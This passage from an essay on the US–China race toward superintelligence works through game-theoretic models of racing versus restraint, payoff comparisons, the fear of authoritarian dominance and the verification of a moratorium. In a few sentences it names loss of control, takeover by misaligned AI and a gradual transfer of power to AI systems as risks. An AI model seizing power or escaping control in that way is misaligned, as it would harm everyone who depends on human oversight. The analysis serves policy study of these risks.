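The result depends most on how bad loss of control would be compared with the benefit of winning. Preemption is most likely when the countries are nearly level, which is a bad sign if the American lead is only a few months. Roussel and colleagues admit there seems to be little room for a moratorium now, but they argue that experts and the public increasingly see superintelligence as dangerous. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Leaders in Washington and Beijing would also make the decision, and they may not share the public's concern. Roussel and colleagues report an opposing view from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which says a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

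In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time, and they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The firms race when the risk of disaster is low, only restraint is stable when it is high, and either can happen in between. Restraint is harder to sustain if each firm's internal progress stays hidden for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds. A secret national project would keep progress hidden for longer.

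Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose their pace repeatedly until AGI arrives. Each can then threaten to accelerate if the other does. The threat works best while AGI is distant and both countries are earning steady returns from ordinary progress. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, the temptation to race for it, relative to those returns, is a ninth as strong as when the chance is 50 per cent. Tan similarly expects verification to become unstable near the end of a race. If so, a country that races first and negotiates afterwards would be seeking an agreement when it would be hardest to keep.

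### How bad a rival's victory would be

People who fear Chinese dominance may have different outcomes in mind, the worst of which is permanent authoritarian rule over the whole world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the common fear that an authoritarian state would spread human-rights abuses, abolish free elections and entrench totalitarian control of the population. China's mass detention of Uyghurs and its suppression of the opposition in Hong Kong are reasons to take this fear seriously.

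A milder fear is coercion, in which other countries keep their governments but have to obey Beijing on matters it cares about. When Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19 in 2020, China restricted imports of Australian barley, beef and wine. A superpower that nobody could resist might do the same on a much larger scale. That would be a serious loss of freedom, but it is much harder to equate with human extinction.

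The usual reply is that people living under a rival still have a future, and the future can change. Stalin's successors released most of the prisoners in his labour camps, and China began its market reforms within a few years of Mao's death. The Soviet Union lasted less than 70 years. After extinction, nobody would be left to make such changes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, but they leave this out of their payoffs, so their numbers may understate the case against racing.

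This reply is weaker if AI would let a regime last forever. In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that totalitarian regimes have tended to soften because leaders died and because their people and officials could see that freer countries were doing better. A world government would have no freer neighbours, and new technology might improve its surveillance or keep its leader alive. Caplan suggested that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. Rendall and colleagues oppose racing but call Aschenbrenner's fear of lasting totalitarian rule reasonable, given how much superintelligence could do to coerce and manipulate people. They add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. Any monopoly could therefore lead to permanent tyranny, and the case for racing depends on how much more likely that would be under Beijing than under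 Washington.

The same disagreement arose during the Cold War. In 1958 Bertrand Russell, who had earlier wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war, wrote that communist domination would be a lesser evil than the extinction of the human race. The philosopher Sidney Hook replied that a West prepared to fight could probably avoid both. People who used the slogan "better dead than red" went further and considered defeat the worse outcome. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warn that officials who think this way about AI might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control".

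Hook's argument does not carry over well to AI. The risk of nuclear war came with a threat that might deter the Soviet Union, and leaders could decide not to carry out that threat. The risk of misalignment comes from building the system itself, and taking that risk does nothing to deter China.

### A worked comparison

On a scale where loss of control scores 0 and an American victory with aligned AI scores 1, a Chinese victory with aligned AI scores v. Someone who sets v at 0.5 would be as content with a guaranteed Chinese victory as with a coin toss between an American victory and loss of control. Someone who sets v close to 0 thinks a Chinese victory is almost as bad as loss of control, and someone who believes "better dead than red" sets v below 0 because they think it is worse.

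Suppose the United States has a 70 per cent chance of winning a race, and the winner's AI has a 30 per cent chance of being misaligned. Racing then scores

0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3v)

Suppose also that if the United States holds back, the rival is certain to win but develops its AI more carefully, with a 10 per cent risk of misalignment. Holding back then scores 0.9v, so racing is better only if v is below about 0.71. At v = 0.5, for example, racing scores 0.595 and holding back scores 0.45.

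Now suppose that when the United States holds back, the rival wins only half the time, and otherwise the two countries develop AI jointly, which also scores 1 if the AI is aligned. Holding back then scores 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5v). At v = 0.5 this is 0.675, which beats racing.

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has good estimates of them. The next table changes one part of the first case at a time.

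| Change to the first case | Racing is better if v is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.71 |
| The US has a 50% chance of winning, not 70% | 0.64 |
| Racing carries a 50% risk of misalignment, not 30% | 0.47 |
| The rival takes a 30% risk even when the US holds back | 1.00 |
| Holding back leads to joint development half the time | 0.17 |

The result depends most on what the rival does if the United States holds back. If the rival wins anyway and is just as reckless, racing is better for anyone who even slightly prefers an American victory. If restraint often leads to cooperation, even people who greatly fear China should hold back. In the extreme case of v = 0, where a Chinese victory is as bad as loss of control, racing scores 0.49. Holding back still scores higher if it cuts the rival's chance of winning to 45 per cent.

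Supporters of racing can fairly object that joint development with an authoritarian government is worth less than an American victory. At v = 0.5, holding back beats racing only if successful joint development scores at least 0.82. An American who thought that sharing control with Beijing would permanently weaken free countries might score it below that.

Katzke and Futerman give an example that shows how much v can matter when the other inputs are fixed. In their example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence, with a 10 per cent chance of losing control. If it stops, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead. They treat Chinese dominance and loss of control as equally bad, which sets v at 0, so a state concerned only with its own survival accepts the 10 per cent risk to avoid the 20 per cent one. If China also had a 10 per cent chance of losing control, and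 continued peace without superintelligence scored 1, stopping would be better for anyone who set v above 0.56. A government may set v much lower than its citizens do, because rulers would lose their power under foreign dominance even if most people's lives went on.

### How rivalry reduces caution

The comparison treats the 30 per cent risk of misalignment as fixed, but racing affects how careful developers are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this effect. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety builds the first AI. That AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

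In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity. The 1 − e term is the same as v in the worked comparison. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out values of e above 1, where a team would prefer disaster to a rival's success.

A team that cuts safety is more likely to win, but its AI is also more likely to fail. Each team adjusts its level of safety until it would gain nothing from changing it further. If n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. When µ is 1, giving up all safety is worth as much as the largest possible difference in capability, and the formulas give these chances of disaster.

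| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Risk is lower when teams have less enmity, meaning they mind less about losing, and when µ is higher, because skill then matters more than taking risks. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, which is an argument for merging them. But a merger could also make the remaining rivals more hostile, which could cancel the benefit. When everyone knows all teams' capabilities, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent both for five teams with enmity of 0.5 and for two teams with enmity of 1.

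Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has more reason to take risks. Fudenberg and Koh find that openness helps restraint, but the firms in their model can watch each other and respond. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their level of safety only once, so information helps them compete but gives them no way to enforce a bargain. Inspections are therefore more useful if they come with an agreement, since simply telling each country how close the other is could make both less careful.

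### Three objections to racing and the need for verification

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that racing is more dangerous than supporters admit, that its prize is less certain, and that countries have better options.

They list five dangers: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of aligned AI, preventive war, a series of shocks that society cannot absorb, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems because competition rewards it. Technical alignment directly addresses only the first. If each danger independently had a 4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 18 per cent, and perfect alignment would lower it only to about 15 per cent. The other dangers call for laws, treaties and public debate, which take time and do not speed up much when AI development does.

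"The Manhattan Trap" adds that safety research is less useful to a project that cannot stop. A test showing that a model is dangerous does little good if the project will train a stronger one anyway. If development goes twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models.

Supporters can reasonably reply that many of these dangers would arrive anyway if China raced alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no opponent is certain to race, and that American restraint would make China less likely to start. They do not say whether a country should race if its opponent is certain to do so. Since China does not clearly seem to be racing yet, their argument against starting a race now is strong, but it would be weaker if China began a crash programme.

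Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race would bring decisive advantage, because a system might dominate only rivals that are far behind. In their example, AI at level 30 might defeat a country at level 15 but not one at level 29. Supporters of a national project can answer that an intelligence explosion could quickly turn a small lead into a large one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such a fast explosion would also make loss of control more likely, though they accept that none of this is conclusive.

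After these two objections, "The Manhattan Trap" lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, and the payoff when both countries race from 2 to 1. Mutual restraint is still worth 3, and holding back alone is worth 0. The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But a country with these payoffs does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, and better by racing if its rival races. Any doubt that the rival will hold back would therefore favour racing. According to the paper, only the order of the numbers matters, but the order alone produces this problem.

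Their case therefore depends on the third objection, that cooperation has benefits of its own. If these raised the value of mutual restraint to 4, a country would hold back when it was more than 50 per cent sure that its rival would too. Countries could agree on safety tests or capability limits, work together against misuse, or share alignment research. Some of this needs little trust. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which help prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want the Soviets to lose control of theirs.

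The strongest practical reply to all three objections is that an agreement not to build superintelligence would need verification. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often reveal military secrets too. Arms control works best when inspectors can tell the forbidden technology from civilian technology and when it is not already in use throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. Satellites could spot its data centres, and whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could provide further checks.

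Katzke and Futerman are probably too optimistic about telling the technologies apart. Companies are improving commercial AI step by step, and a model that writes software for customers can also do AI research. A government might also hide a data centre inside a factory that already used a lot of power. They concede that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. They expect little need for enforcement, since no country in a trust dilemma wants to race alone, but a government that prefers dominance would not share that reluctance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions, but admit there are few concrete proposals for enforcement strong enough to work.

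Verification can be slow to catch violations, provided that it catches a secret project before the project can win. If inspectors took two months to discover that China was cheating, and both countries could work at the same speed, a United States that had paused with a four-month lead would still be two months ahead, while one that had paused with a one-month lead would be a month behind.
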